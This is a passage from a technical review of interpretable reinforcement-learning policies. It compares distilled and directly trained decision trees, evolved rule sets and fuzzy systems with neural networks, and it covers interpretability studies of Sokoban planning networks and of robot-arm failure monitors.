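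The Pong tree receives numbers that a separate program extracts, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the screen image. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, against 4,189 for the network.

Few people would read 385 rules, but Bastani and colleagues were mainly interested in formal verification. A tree makes proofs easier because each leaf covers a simple region of states. In one test, they computed how far a Pong state could change before the controller chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network trained on the same inputs, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for each of four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

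Toy Pong is a simplified game in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never misses the ball. They couldn't check an endless game directly, so they tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. This would cover the whole game, because the same claim applies again after each return. They wrote the tree's rules, the ball's motion and the negation of this claim as one logical formula, and used Z3 to search for a counterexample.

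Z3 found a fault in the distilled tree, even though the tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The original network handled this case correctly, which suggests that distillation introduced the error.

Bastani and colleagues could fix the fault either by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the fault occurs, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The first fix shows an advantage of rules, since it would be hard to correct one region of a network without affecting others. The second changes the game instead of the controller, so it helps only when engineers can alter the machine.

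The cart-pole proof is weaker because it covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the pole would settle upright, but neither the network nor its tree had this property, because a perfect score requires only that the pole doesn't fall. The tree could only be as stable as the controller it was distilled from, so they got a stable one by distilling a classical control method instead of a network and using a linear formula in each leaf. More recently, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applied the same approach to teams of drones.

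### Students that are not plain trees

A decision tree that tests one input at a time can only divide the state space with boundaries parallel to its axes, so it needs many tests to follow a diagonal. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *MoËT* on a square grid where the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER's tree has 9 nodes on a 5×5 grid and 21 on a 10×10 grid. MoËT uses weighted sums of the inputs to divide the states among several small trees, and on this task it needs only 3 nodes, whatever the size of the grid.

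MoËT had a higher return and fidelity than VIPER in most of the tests on five standard tasks. On CartPole, its best students agreed with the teacher in over 99 per cent of states, against 97 per cent for a VIPER tree six questions deep. One of them amounts to a single test. The cart goes right if

2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart velocity + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × pole angular velocity > −1

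and otherwise goes left. This has nearly the same form as the balancing equation that Hein and colleagues evolved without a teacher, so on this task distillation and evolution led to much the same kind of policy. The reader has one line to check, but must be comfortable with a sum of four quantities in different units. Larger mixtures are also harder to verify. Proofs for two trees took 6 to 12 seconds, while some for eight trees took more than five minutes.

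*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that avoids copying errors by converting the network exactly. It applies to networks like the FrozenLake example in the first section, whose hidden units output either zero or a weighted sum. Each of that network's eight hidden units switches between the two at a straight line across the map. Eight lines divide a plane into at most 37 regions, and within each region the scores for the four moves are weighted sums of the inputs. The converted tree tests which side of the lines a state lies on, and then which score is highest. It chooses the same action as the network in every state, so its fidelity is 100 per cent.

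The tree's size can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Its questions are also weighted sums, so the conversion does little to help a human reader. Chang and colleagues intend to keep running the network and use the tree for proofs. The tree made proofs up to 21 times faster on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole, but exact proofs over a whole episode were still slow. Even for a network with a single hidden unit, a MountainCar proof covering more than 64 steps took over 16 hours with the tree. For longer episodes, Chang and colleagues used a method that computes an outer limit on the states the system can reach, a few steps at a time.

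Trees have another drawback when the action is continuous, such as a force. Each leaf outputs a constant, so the force jumps whenever the state crosses a boundary between leaves. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) saw a pole-balancing tree's force switch direction rapidly where the teacher's force was smooth. This switching would cause wear on a real machine.

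Fuzzy students can blend their rules and so avoid such jumps, but Gevaert and colleagues chose them mainly to get a short list of rules. Their student starts with one rule for each cluster of similar states and actions in the teacher's episodes. It then runs the task while learning from the teacher's outputs, as in DAgger. Afterwards, the program merges nearly identical fuzzy sets and deletes conditions with almost no influence. On MountainCar, this removed every condition on position. The two remaining rules push the car in whichever direction it is rolling and never use the third action, not pushing.

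LunarLander was harder. Four rules matched the teacher in about half of the runs, and six did so more consistently. The program had to ignore the two inputs that show whether the legs are touching the ground, because they are always 0 or 1 and led to meaningless fuzzy sets. Gevaert and colleagues concede that the resulting policy is hard to summarise, although the rules show that vertical speed and rate of turn matter most.

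### Training a tree without a teacher

Some researchers agree that gradients are the best way to learn a policy but see no need for a teacher. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents DTPO, a method that starts with a one-leaf tree that chooses every action with equal probability. In each round, DTPO runs the current tree on the task for 10,000 steps, calculates how the probability of each action taken should change to raise the return, and grows a new tree to predict the adjusted probabilities. It keeps the new tree if it scores better on the training objective. After training, each leaf takes its most probable action. A neural network estimates returns during training but isn't part of the finished policy.

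Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER, limiting the trees from both methods to 16 leaves. They used a deep Q-network as VIPER's teacher and also trained a network with PPO. The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | VIPER's teacher | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4×4 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| FrozenLake, 8×8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
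| FrozenLake, 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 0.00 | 49.30 | 0.00 | 53.20 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

VIPER's result depends heavily on its teacher. When the Q-network failed, as in three-dimensional navigation, the tree had no useful policy to copy. VIPER usually beat DTPO when the Q-network did well, by a wide margin on the larger FrozenLake maps. Tic-tac-toe is an exception, since the teacher was excellent but DTPO found a better 16-leaf tree than VIPER could distil from it. This supports direct training, because a method that applies the size limit from the start can search for policies that fit within it, while a teacher may learn a strategy that has no short description.

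Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, object to distillation because the policy researchers train is not the one they read. Their method, SYMPOL, trains a tree with PPO. The tree makes yes-or-no decisions when it runs, but SYMPOL calculates each update as if those decisions changed smoothly, which provides a gradient to follow. Training can be unstable because a change to the top decision redirects every state below it, so SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on.

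Marton and colleagues found almost no difference between SYMPOL's scores in training and in use, while distilled trees did much worse than the networks they came from. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes. They scored −57 on LunarLander, compared with −150 for distilled trees with about 290 nodes. But the network scored 241, so direct training removed the copying error but not the loss in performance from using a small tree. *DiPRL* (2026), which also trains readable policies directly, likewise reports that VIPER does well on simple tasks and falls behind its teacher on harder ones.

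Marton and colleagues also give an example of a fault visible in a tree. In DistShift, an agent must cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava. Every method solved the task, but SYMPOL's tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid the lava. It had no rule for finding the goal, which was always in the same corner during training. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained it with random positions, and the new tree included rules for recognising the goal.

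The SYMPOL paper argues that a distilled tree would be less trustworthy on DistShift because it might not match the network, but a mismatch matters only if the network keeps running. The distilled trees scored slightly higher than SYMPOL's, at about 0.95 against 0.94, so distillation caused no measurable loss in performance on DistShift.

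## The case for keeping the network

Evolved rules, evolved code and distilled trees all replace the network at runtime. Some researchers would rather keep the network and learn to interpret it, and they give three independent arguments for doing so.

### Size matters more than form

Lipton was arguing against the habit of calling a model readable just because it is a tree or a list of rules. Applied to policies, the argument goes like this:

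1. To understand a whole policy, a person has to be able to go through all of it in a reasonable time.
2. The time this takes depends on how much there is to go through, whether that consists of rules or weights.
3. On some tasks, a network is much smaller than any rule set that performs as well.
4. On those tasks, replacing the network with rules makes the policy harder to understand.

Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but adds that the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. A tree with a million leaves would be too large under any reading of the word.

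The diagonal grid task from the previous section shows how a network can be smaller than a decision tree. VIPER's tree grew with the grid, but a network needs only one unit to subtract the row from the column and check the sign. However, a rule could make the same comparison ("IF column > row") if the search allowed such conditions, so the network's size advantage depends partly on what a rule may contain.

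*Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018) describes a system that separates describing the screen from choosing a move. The network that chose the move had no hidden units and up to a hundred times fewer neurons than the networks it was compared with, but its scores on ten Atari games were comparable. The researchers left out games with many small moving parts or complex dynamics.

Counting neurons understates how much there is to read. Each neuron has a weight for every input, so with 100 inputs, six neurons have at least 600 weights. The inputs here are also learned image patterns without names, so a person could work through the sums and still not know what the policy is doing.

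Lipton uses a separate term, *decomposable*, for a model in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A network's weights usually have no such explanation, so even on Lipton's account, a small network has only one of the properties that make a model transparent.

Rudin points out that a large rule set can still give short reasons. If a bank refuses a loan when any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades", a refused customer needs to see only one condition that applies. The decisions of a controller that brakes when any of its conditions holds could be explained the same way. Those of XCS could not, because its matching rules vote and no single rule settles the action.

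Rudin also thinks many rule sets are longer than they need to be. Common methods add one condition at a time and can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. A fair test would therefore compare a compact network with the shortest adequate rule set, which is hard to find.

Kohler and colleagues found that networks can be shorter than rules, and anyone can measure this for a given task. Testing whether length predicts how well people understand a policy requires experiments with people. What should count as understanding a whole policy is a matter of definition that no experiment will settle.

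### Rules need named inputs

The FrozenLake rules are readable because everyone knows what a row and a column are. Many agents receive camera images or text instead, which leads to the second argument:

1. A rule is readable only if its reader knows what its inputs mean.
2. Images and text arrive as pixels and characters, which have to be turned into meaningful inputs first.
3. For most images and text, only a neural network can do this accurately enough.
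4. A rule-based controller for such tasks therefore depends on a network that nobody can read, and an error there can cause a wrong action even if every rule is correct.

To apply the rule "IF the customer is threatening to leave THEN offer a refund", some model has to decide whether a message amounts to a threat to leave. Most of the difficulty is in that judgement, so the rule is less clear than it looks.

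Lipton adds that simple models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the performance of networks, which usually work on raw or lightly processed data. The simple model's inputs may therefore be harder to understand than the network's. Even inputs with familiar names can be hard to interpret. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

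In research on Atari games, readable policies usually get their inputs ready-made. *OCAtari* (2023) describes a widely used set of games in which the agent receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. In this form, a state of Pong is just 20 numbers. The software finds the objects either by processing the image or by reading the game's 128 bytes of memory. A robot in a kitchen has no such memory from which to read the position of a cup. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent work on interpretable agents assumes a deep-learning system that extracts the objects.

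Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tested a system that has to detect object positions instead of being given them. A neural detector, trained without labelled examples, finds the objects on the screen. Fixed formulas turn their positions into quantities such as distances and speeds, and a rule set distilled from a network chooses the action. The table shows average scores over five episodes for the version whose rules did best with detected positions. The highest possible scores are 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

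| Controller | Input | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Screen images | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Network | True positions | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules | True positions | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network | Detected positions | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | Detected positions | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, turning the network into rules lowered the score by less than two points when the positions were exact. With detected positions, the network's score fell by 28 points and the rules' score by 39. Grandien and colleagues conclude that errors can accumulate from one stage to the next. In Pong, the detector did little harm to the best version, but rules from the other three versions they tried lost on average. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player, an error that someone reading only the rules could not notice.

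These results support the argument, but they also suggest that splitting the controller, while it doesn't remove the opacity, confines it to a part whose output people can test. Grandien and colleagues found the fault in Skiing by comparing the detected objects with the real ones, type by type. A network that goes straight from pixels to actions has no intermediate output to check in this way.

The inputs also don't always have to come from a network. The Car Racing program that Hu and colleagues evolved finds the track with ordinary image-processing functions, although a simulated track is much easier to find than a real road. Researchers can test how widely this works and how much the gap in Boxing would narrow with better detectors.

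Named inputs don't guarantee a sensible policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of Atari agents on simplified versions of their games. Agents that received objects as inputs handled changes in appearance better, but some still relied on shortcuts that failed when the game's dynamics changed. These agents used networks to choose their actions, and a rule set might have made the shortcuts visible, as a tree did for the wall-following agent in DistShift.

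### The most capable agents are networks

The third argument is about where inspection is most useful:

1. Inspection matters most for the most capable agents, because they can do the most harm.
2. In 2026 these agents are large neural models, and no rule set comes close to matching them.
3. By studying such a network directly, researchers can learn enough to help people oversee it.
4. Learning to read networks therefore deserves more effort than replacing them.

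The starting point is a judgement about priorities, which someone responsible for a single turbine may reasonably reject. The claim about today's agents is a matter of fact. The best evolved programs for control tasks come from large language models, so people who run readable code may still depend on a network to write it. The main dispute is over how much researchers can learn from a network's internal workings.

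Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network plans ahead after learning the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

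Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. For each layer, Bush and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a square's 32 numbers to predict which way the agent will next push a box off that square (up, down, left, right or never). A second kind of probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they form connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent has moved. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improve if the agent has to wait a few steps before acting.

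A probe might find patterns that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the stored numbers. If g holds the numbers for a square and w the probe's weights for "never", they replaced g with

g′ = g + w

along the shorter of two routes, and added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one. With changes to the last layer, the agent walked the longer way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the longer way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The plan that the probes read therefore does influence what the agent does.

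In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of another network of the same design. Each channel holds one number per square, and they found that 59 of them store parts of the plan. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

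Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the weights build the plan. Some weights extend a route by one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase dead ends. If two routes compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They had to replace the output stage because the original fits only the smaller board.

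The agent's plan contains no record of route length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. This would be hard to learn from watching the agent. It loses 0.1 points for each step in training and usually takes the shorter route, so an observer would assume that it compares lengths.

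Sokoban is a favourable case, however. The network's numbers are laid out like the board, so researchers can draw its plan on the puzzle. Language models have no such layout. Even in Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. They note that the explanations in Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku hold only for the prompts examined, while an analysis of weights applies to every input. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents with a more general design learn to plan in other environments.

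Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, worked with larger networks that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of internal numbers x as a sum of a few learned features:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each u is a feature's fixed direction and each α is that feature's strength. Training minimises the error of this sum plus a penalty on the total strength, so most features are zero at any moment. Ahmed and colleagues listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was strongly active, and then tested the names on new episodes.

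When the gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the network got the bowl's position wrong or triggered the grip too early. If the feature for closing is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, the monitor reports that the grip was triggered too early. On one of the three networks, the named features detected failures with a score of 0.991, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full set of internal numbers scored 0.988 and gave twice as many false alarms. For 12 of the 14 motions tested on another network, holding a single feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92 per cent of steps.

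The monitor can only report causes on the researchers' list. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder may not contain the concept someone is looking for, so failing to find a feature for a dangerous behaviour doesn't show that the network lacks the behaviour. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a partial remedy for a game-playing agent, training the features to reproduce the agent's score for each action as well as its internal numbers. Researchers also disagree about how general such features are. Swann and colleagues concluded earlier in 2026 that at most one in ten applies across many scenes, but Ahmed and colleagues attribute that result to how the features were extracted and named.

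### Rudin's reply

Advocates of interpretable models don't deny that researchers can learn something from a network. They question why anyone should run one when a readable model would do. Rudin's argument has four steps:

1. An explanation of a network can be wrong about it, and the reader often can't tell when.
2. On many tasks, a model simple enough to read performs as well.
3. On those tasks, the network adds a risk without improving performance.
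4. Nobody should therefore use a network for high-stakes decisions of that kind.

One explanation in the Sokoban research was partly wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They managed to change the agent's next move in 20.7 per cent of cases when they used a probe for the agent's own movement, and in 53.2 per cent when they changed the channels they had identified.

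People can compare a stand-in model with the network only by its outputs. When they study the network directly, as in the same example, they can test a claim about a channel by changing that channel. Such experiments can reduce the risk of a wrong explanation but not remove it. A complete explanation would also strengthen Rudin's case, because anyone who fully understood the Sokoban network could write its search as an ordinary program and run that instead.

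Rudin's best-known evidence on performance concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if published, so the comparison is a better argument against secrecy than against networks. Her work on failures in New York's power grid is more relevant. The algorithms' performance there differed by at most 1 per cent, and being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

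She also gives a reason to expect such results. Limited data usually leave many different models almost equally accurate, and she calls this group of models a *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This argument may apply less well to policies. A simulator can supply as many episodes as researchers have the computing power to run, so fewer policies will seem equally good merely because data are scarce, although some tasks, like MountainCar, clearly have many good policies.

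Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) show in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a small decision tree that tests weighted sums of the inputs can always solve their mazes optimally. Kohler and colleagues object that this proves only that small trees exist, and that nobody has shown people can read them.

Researchers can test, task by task, whether a readable model performs as well as a neural network. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same problem. A stricter rule would ban the black box wherever an interpretable model does equally well.

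For images, Rudin concedes that networks have large advantages and that interpretability is much harder to define. Her group's solution is still a network. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training pictures and weighting the similarities. It is about as accurate as the networks it was built from. A user can see which parts the network matched, but learned weights still determine how similar two parts are.

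## Whether evolved rule sets stay small as tasks grow

Lipton's objection concerns length, because a person can check five rules but not 5,000. Evolved rules are therefore a real alternative to a network only if they stay short on tasks larger than MountainCar, which three fuzzy rules can solve. The most direct evidence comes from Bishop and colleagues, who counted the rules that two evolutionary systems used on FrozenLake maps of three sizes.

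### XCS and PPL-ST on twelve frozen lakes

The maps measured 4×4, 8×8 and 12×12 and had 11, 53 and 114 tiles the player can stand on. Each map came in four versions, with a chance of slipping of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, for 12 settings in total. FrozenLake's default chance is two in three, higher than any used here. Bishop and colleagues trained XCSF (a form of XCS) with linear predictions and their own Pittsburgh system, PPL-ST, 30 times on each setting. A policy's score was its average return over all starting tiles, as a fraction of an optimal policy's.

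XCS and PPL-ST learn so differently that it is hard to compare them fairly. Bishop and colleagues gave both the same number of breeding events, up to 84,000 per run. But each event produces two new rules in XCS and two complete rule sets in PPL-ST, so PPL-ST got far more computing time.

PPL-ST scored significantly higher in six settings and significantly lower in four, with no significant difference in the other two. It scored higher on all three maps when the chance of slipping was 0.5, but lower on the 12×12 map at 0.1 and 0.3. Bishop and colleagues rejected their prediction that PPL-ST would stay consistently ahead as the routes got longer and the ice more slippery.

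The number of rules differed much more clearly. The table gives averages over the 30 runs. An acting rule is one that contributes to the estimate for the chosen move on at least one tile.

| Map | Chance of slipping | XCS, all rules | XCS, acting rules | PPL-ST, all rules | PPL-ST, acting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0 | 144.0 | 63.8 | 7 | 6.0 |
| 4×4 | 0.1 | 179.4 | 68.9 | 7 | 6.7 |
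| 4×4 | 0.3 | 194.9 | 83.4 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 4×4 | 0.5 | 202.5 | 108.2 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 8×8 | 0 | 521.4 | 261.9 | 21 | 17.8 |
| 8×8 | 0.1 | 594.6 | 236.0 | 21 | 17.4 |
| 8×8 | 0.3 | 615.7 | 272.2 | 21 | 18.4 |
| 8×8 | 0.5 | 591.7 | 321.0 | 21 | 18.4 |
| 12×12 | 0 | 1,124.0 | 539.8 | 42 | 33.1 |
| 12×12 | 0.1 | 1,264.2 | 527.3 | 42 | 34.5 |
| 12×12 | 0.3 | 1,458.9 | 697.6 | 42 | 35.2 |
| 12×12 | 0.5 | 1,303.1 | 790.4 | 42 | 34.1 |

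On the 8×8 map with a slip of 0.3, XCS had 272.2 acting rules and PPL-ST had 18.4. The player can stand on only 53 tiles, so XCS used about five rules per tile. A table with one line per tile would describe the same behaviour in a fifth of the length. XCS also learns the returns of the moves it rejects, but a table of returns for all four moves on each tile would have only 212 entries, while XCS's full population averaged 616 rules.

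PPL-ST shortens the list to about one acting rule for every three tiles. But each rule holds nine numbers: four bounds, a move, three weights for predicting the return and an estimate of its variance. The 18.4 rules therefore contain about 166 numbers, compared with 53 moves in the table, and a reader needs most of those numbers to work out which rule applies where several match.

PPL-ST's rule counts are also weak evidence about how rule sets grow with the task, because Bishop and colleagues fixed the length of its rule sets in advance, at 7, 21 and 42. Nobody knows whether the 12×12 maps need 42 rules, or whether 42 are enough. PPL-ST seemed to be still improving on those maps when training ended, so its losses there could come from too few rules or too little training.

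Its scores are probably slightly inflated too. Each is the score of the best rule set in the population, measured on the same walks that decided its fitness, so a set can rank first because of lucky slips. In two settings, including the 8×8 map with a slip of 0.3, PPL-ST's average score was higher than the optimal policy's, which is possible only through this kind of luck.

In the largest settings, each of 672 rule sets played 3,430 episodes per generation, 10 to update the rules' predictions and 3,420 to measure fitness. A single run of 250 generations therefore took about 576 million episodes, several orders of magnitude more than XCS needed. From the slippery 4×4 map to the slippery 12×12 map, the number of tiles grows tenfold and the number of episodes sixtyfold. The episodes can run in parallel, but the method would be impractical for a task with slow simulations.

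### Why Michigan populations bloat

XCS's 616 rules are far more than the task requires. In a Michigan system, the population is both the policy and the pool of parents for the search, and the search tends to work better with a large pool. Heider and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that the population limit should be ten times the number of rules in a good solution. XCS deletes no rules until it reaches the population limit, so the population tends to fill up whether or not the extra rules are useful.

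Many of the rules are also new. XCS keeps breeding rules until training ends, and Bishop and Gallagher (2020) point out in *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning* that the latest ones have had no time to become accurate. A printout of the final population still includes them.

Subsumption removes only some of the redundancy, because it discards a child rule only when the child lies entirely inside an accurate parent. If one rule covers rows 0 to 3 and another covers rows 1 to 4, they agree on most tiles, but both stay because neither contains the other. Slippery ice probably leaves more redundant rules in place, because fewer parents then count as accurate. Even with an extension that estimates how much of the error comes from the ice, the number of acting rules in XCS on the 4×4 map rose from 64 to 108 as the chance of slipping went from 0 to 0.5.

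### Deleting rules after training

The usual remedy is compaction, and Bishop and colleagues did not apply it to the populations in the table. Bishop and Gallagher had designed a method for it two years earlier. It goes through every combination of a tile and a move:

1. It collects the rules that match the tile and recommend the move.
2. It sorts them by quality, for example by fitness.
3. It marks rules for keeping, best first, until their combined quality reaches a share 1 − ρ of the group's total.
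4. When it has been through every combination, it deletes all the rules it never marked.

Suppose a group has four rules with fitness values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With ρ at 0.3, the fitness values of the marked rules must add up to at least 0.7, so the method keeps the first two. With ρ at 0.99, it keeps only the first.

Compaction keeps at least one rule for every combination, so every tile still has a move. Deleting all rules with little experience could leave some tiles without one. The 8×8 map has 212 combinations, so at a ρ of 0.99 at most about 212 rules can remain. Usually fewer do, because one rule is often the best in several groups.

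Bishop and Gallagher trained XCSF 30 times on the 8×8 map without slipping and 30 times with a slip of 0.1. Compaction removed a large share of the distinct rules, while the average error of the predicted returns stayed about the same or fell slightly. The compacted policies chose as many optimal moves as before on the map without slipping, and slightly fewer on the map with it.

This small loss was serious for some policies. Bishop and Gallagher ran each slippery-map policy from the top left corner up to 150 times, and it passed if it reached the goal 100 times. All 30 policies passed before compaction, but two failed after compaction with ρ at 0.99. One of the two chose an optimal move on 75 per cent of tiles before compaction and 72 per cent afterwards. Other policies changed a great deal but still passed. One policy's average number of steps to the goal rose from 15 to 33, and another's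 fell from 33 to 15.

An average error can hide such changes because the policy takes the move with the highest estimate, even if the lead is tiny. Deleting a few low-weight rules might lower the estimate for "down" from 0.62 to 0.60 while "right" stays at 0.61. The average error hardly changes, but the player now goes right. In the rightmost column, the player then pushes against the edge of the map until a slip moves it to another tile. Bishop and Gallagher found that a few such tiles often explained the longer walks.

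When they kept the least fit rules instead of the fittest, 11 of the 30 policies failed, so it matters which rules survive. But the other 19 still passed, which suggests that the test is lenient and that a stricter one might have shown more than two failures among the policies that kept their fittest rules. Someone who compacts a population in order to read it should therefore retest the compacted policy and run it in place of the original. Otherwise, Rudin's objection to stand-ins applies.

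This compaction method has to visit every combination of state and action, which is impossible when the inputs are continuous. It could visit a sample of states instead, but would then lose its guarantee that the rules leave no gaps. Heider and colleagues add that most other compaction methods are only for classification.

### Long rules and full grids

A small rule set can still contain very long rules. FrozenLake has two inputs, so each rule needs two intervals, one for rows and one for columns. LunarLander has eight inputs, so each rule needs eight intervals, or 16 bounds, and a rule over 150 sensors needs 300 bounds. Linear predictions add a weight for every input. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that with many inputs, individual rules may be hard to read even when there are few rules.

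Omitting conditions that have no effect shortens rules a little. In the SupRB rule for concrete, for example, the interval for blast furnace slag spans every possible value, so a program could leave it out of the printed rule. Four other intervals span most of their range, but omitting those would change where the rule applies.

Fuzzy rules with a shared vocabulary have the opposite problem, since each rule is short but the number of combinations explodes. With four words per input, a full grid over d inputs has

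4ᵈ cells

A rule table with four levels per input has 16 cells for two inputs, 256 for four and 65,536 for eight. At ten seconds per rule, reading a full eight-input table would take 182 hours. Fuzzy MoCoCo can leave most cells blank, but its search still has to set every cell, either to blank or to a rule.

The genetic programming method of Hein and colleagues, which can leave inputs out, provides encouraging evidence that evolved control rules can stay short when most inputs are unnecessary. But the 180 possible inputs in their industrial benchmark came from only six measurements, so the problem was smaller than the input count suggests.

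### Large classification problems

The best results for evolved rules come from classification, where the system gives one answer and immediately learns whether it was right. The standard test of scale is the multiplexer problem, whose input is k address bits followed by 2ᵏ data bits. The correct answer is the data bit at the position given by the address bits.

In the 6-bit version, two address bits choose among four data bits. The rule 10##1# → 1 covers inputs whose address is 10 and whose data bit at that position is 1. Each rule fixes the address and one data bit, so a complete list needs 2 × 2ᵏ rules, where k is the number of address bits. That is 8 rules for 6 bits and 256 for 135 bits, where the address has seven bits and the data 128. Those 256 rules cover all of the roughly 4.4 × 10⁴⁰ values a 135-bit string can take. The shortest complete list therefore grows only about as fast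 as the length of the input.

Evolutionary systems have learned the 135-bit multiplexer by solving smaller versions first and reusing useful parts of the resulting rules to build rules for larger versions. This reuse makes the rules' conditions richer than strings of 0, 1 and #.

The multiplexer suits simple rules unusually well, but the even-parity problem does not. Its answer depends on whether the number of 1s is even, so flipping any bit changes it. An accurate rule therefore cannot ignore any bit, and each rule covers exactly one string. Twenty bits require more than a million rules, even though the principle can be stated in one sentence. The length of a rule set depends heavily on what its conditions can express.

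*A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* describes a system with a richer language. It treats a hard problem as a series of easier ones and can reuse what it learned on each in the next. It learns the general logic of the multiplexer, even parity and two other problems, so it can solve them for any number of bits. The researchers had to supply basic operations and at least a vague idea of which easier problems might help. The solution is also closer to a short program than to a list of if-then rules, so a reader has to understand the learned functions as well as the rules that use them.

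Success on these problems does not carry over easily to control. In *Evolution of control with learning classifier systems*, XCS learns to steer networks of on-off switches by intervening on one switch at a time. One network that gave it trouble had five switches, and so only 32 possible states. The paper suggests that the network's long cycles of states caused the trouble, and it names XCS's known difficulty with long chains of actions as the most pressing area for further work.

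Other large successes come from biology, and these are also classification tasks. *Principled design of Evolutionary Learning Systems for Large Scale Data Mining* (Franco Gaviria, 2013) extends BioHEL, a system that evolves rules one at a time. BioHEL was among the best methods for predicting protein structure in an international assessment in 2008 and 2010. Because nothing in BioHEL controls the rule set as a whole, it tends to produce more rules than necessary, and those rules may be less general than they could be. Franco Gaviria added steps that prune and clean the rules after training, and judged the system by its accuracy, number of rules and running time.

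ExSTraCS, a descendant of XCS for noisy biomedical data, includes a compaction step and can use expert knowledge to choose which inputs new rules refer to. *Survival-LCS* extends it from classification to predicting how long patients survive. None of this work involves an agent whose actions change what it observes next, so it supports the claim that evolution can handle large data sets, but not that evolution can find short policies.

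### Fuzzy trees for air combat

The most ambitious results in control come from simulated air combat. *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) describes dividing a decision among several small fuzzy systems, some of which use the outputs of others, to avoid needing a rule for every combination of input values. A genetic algorithm trains all the systems together.

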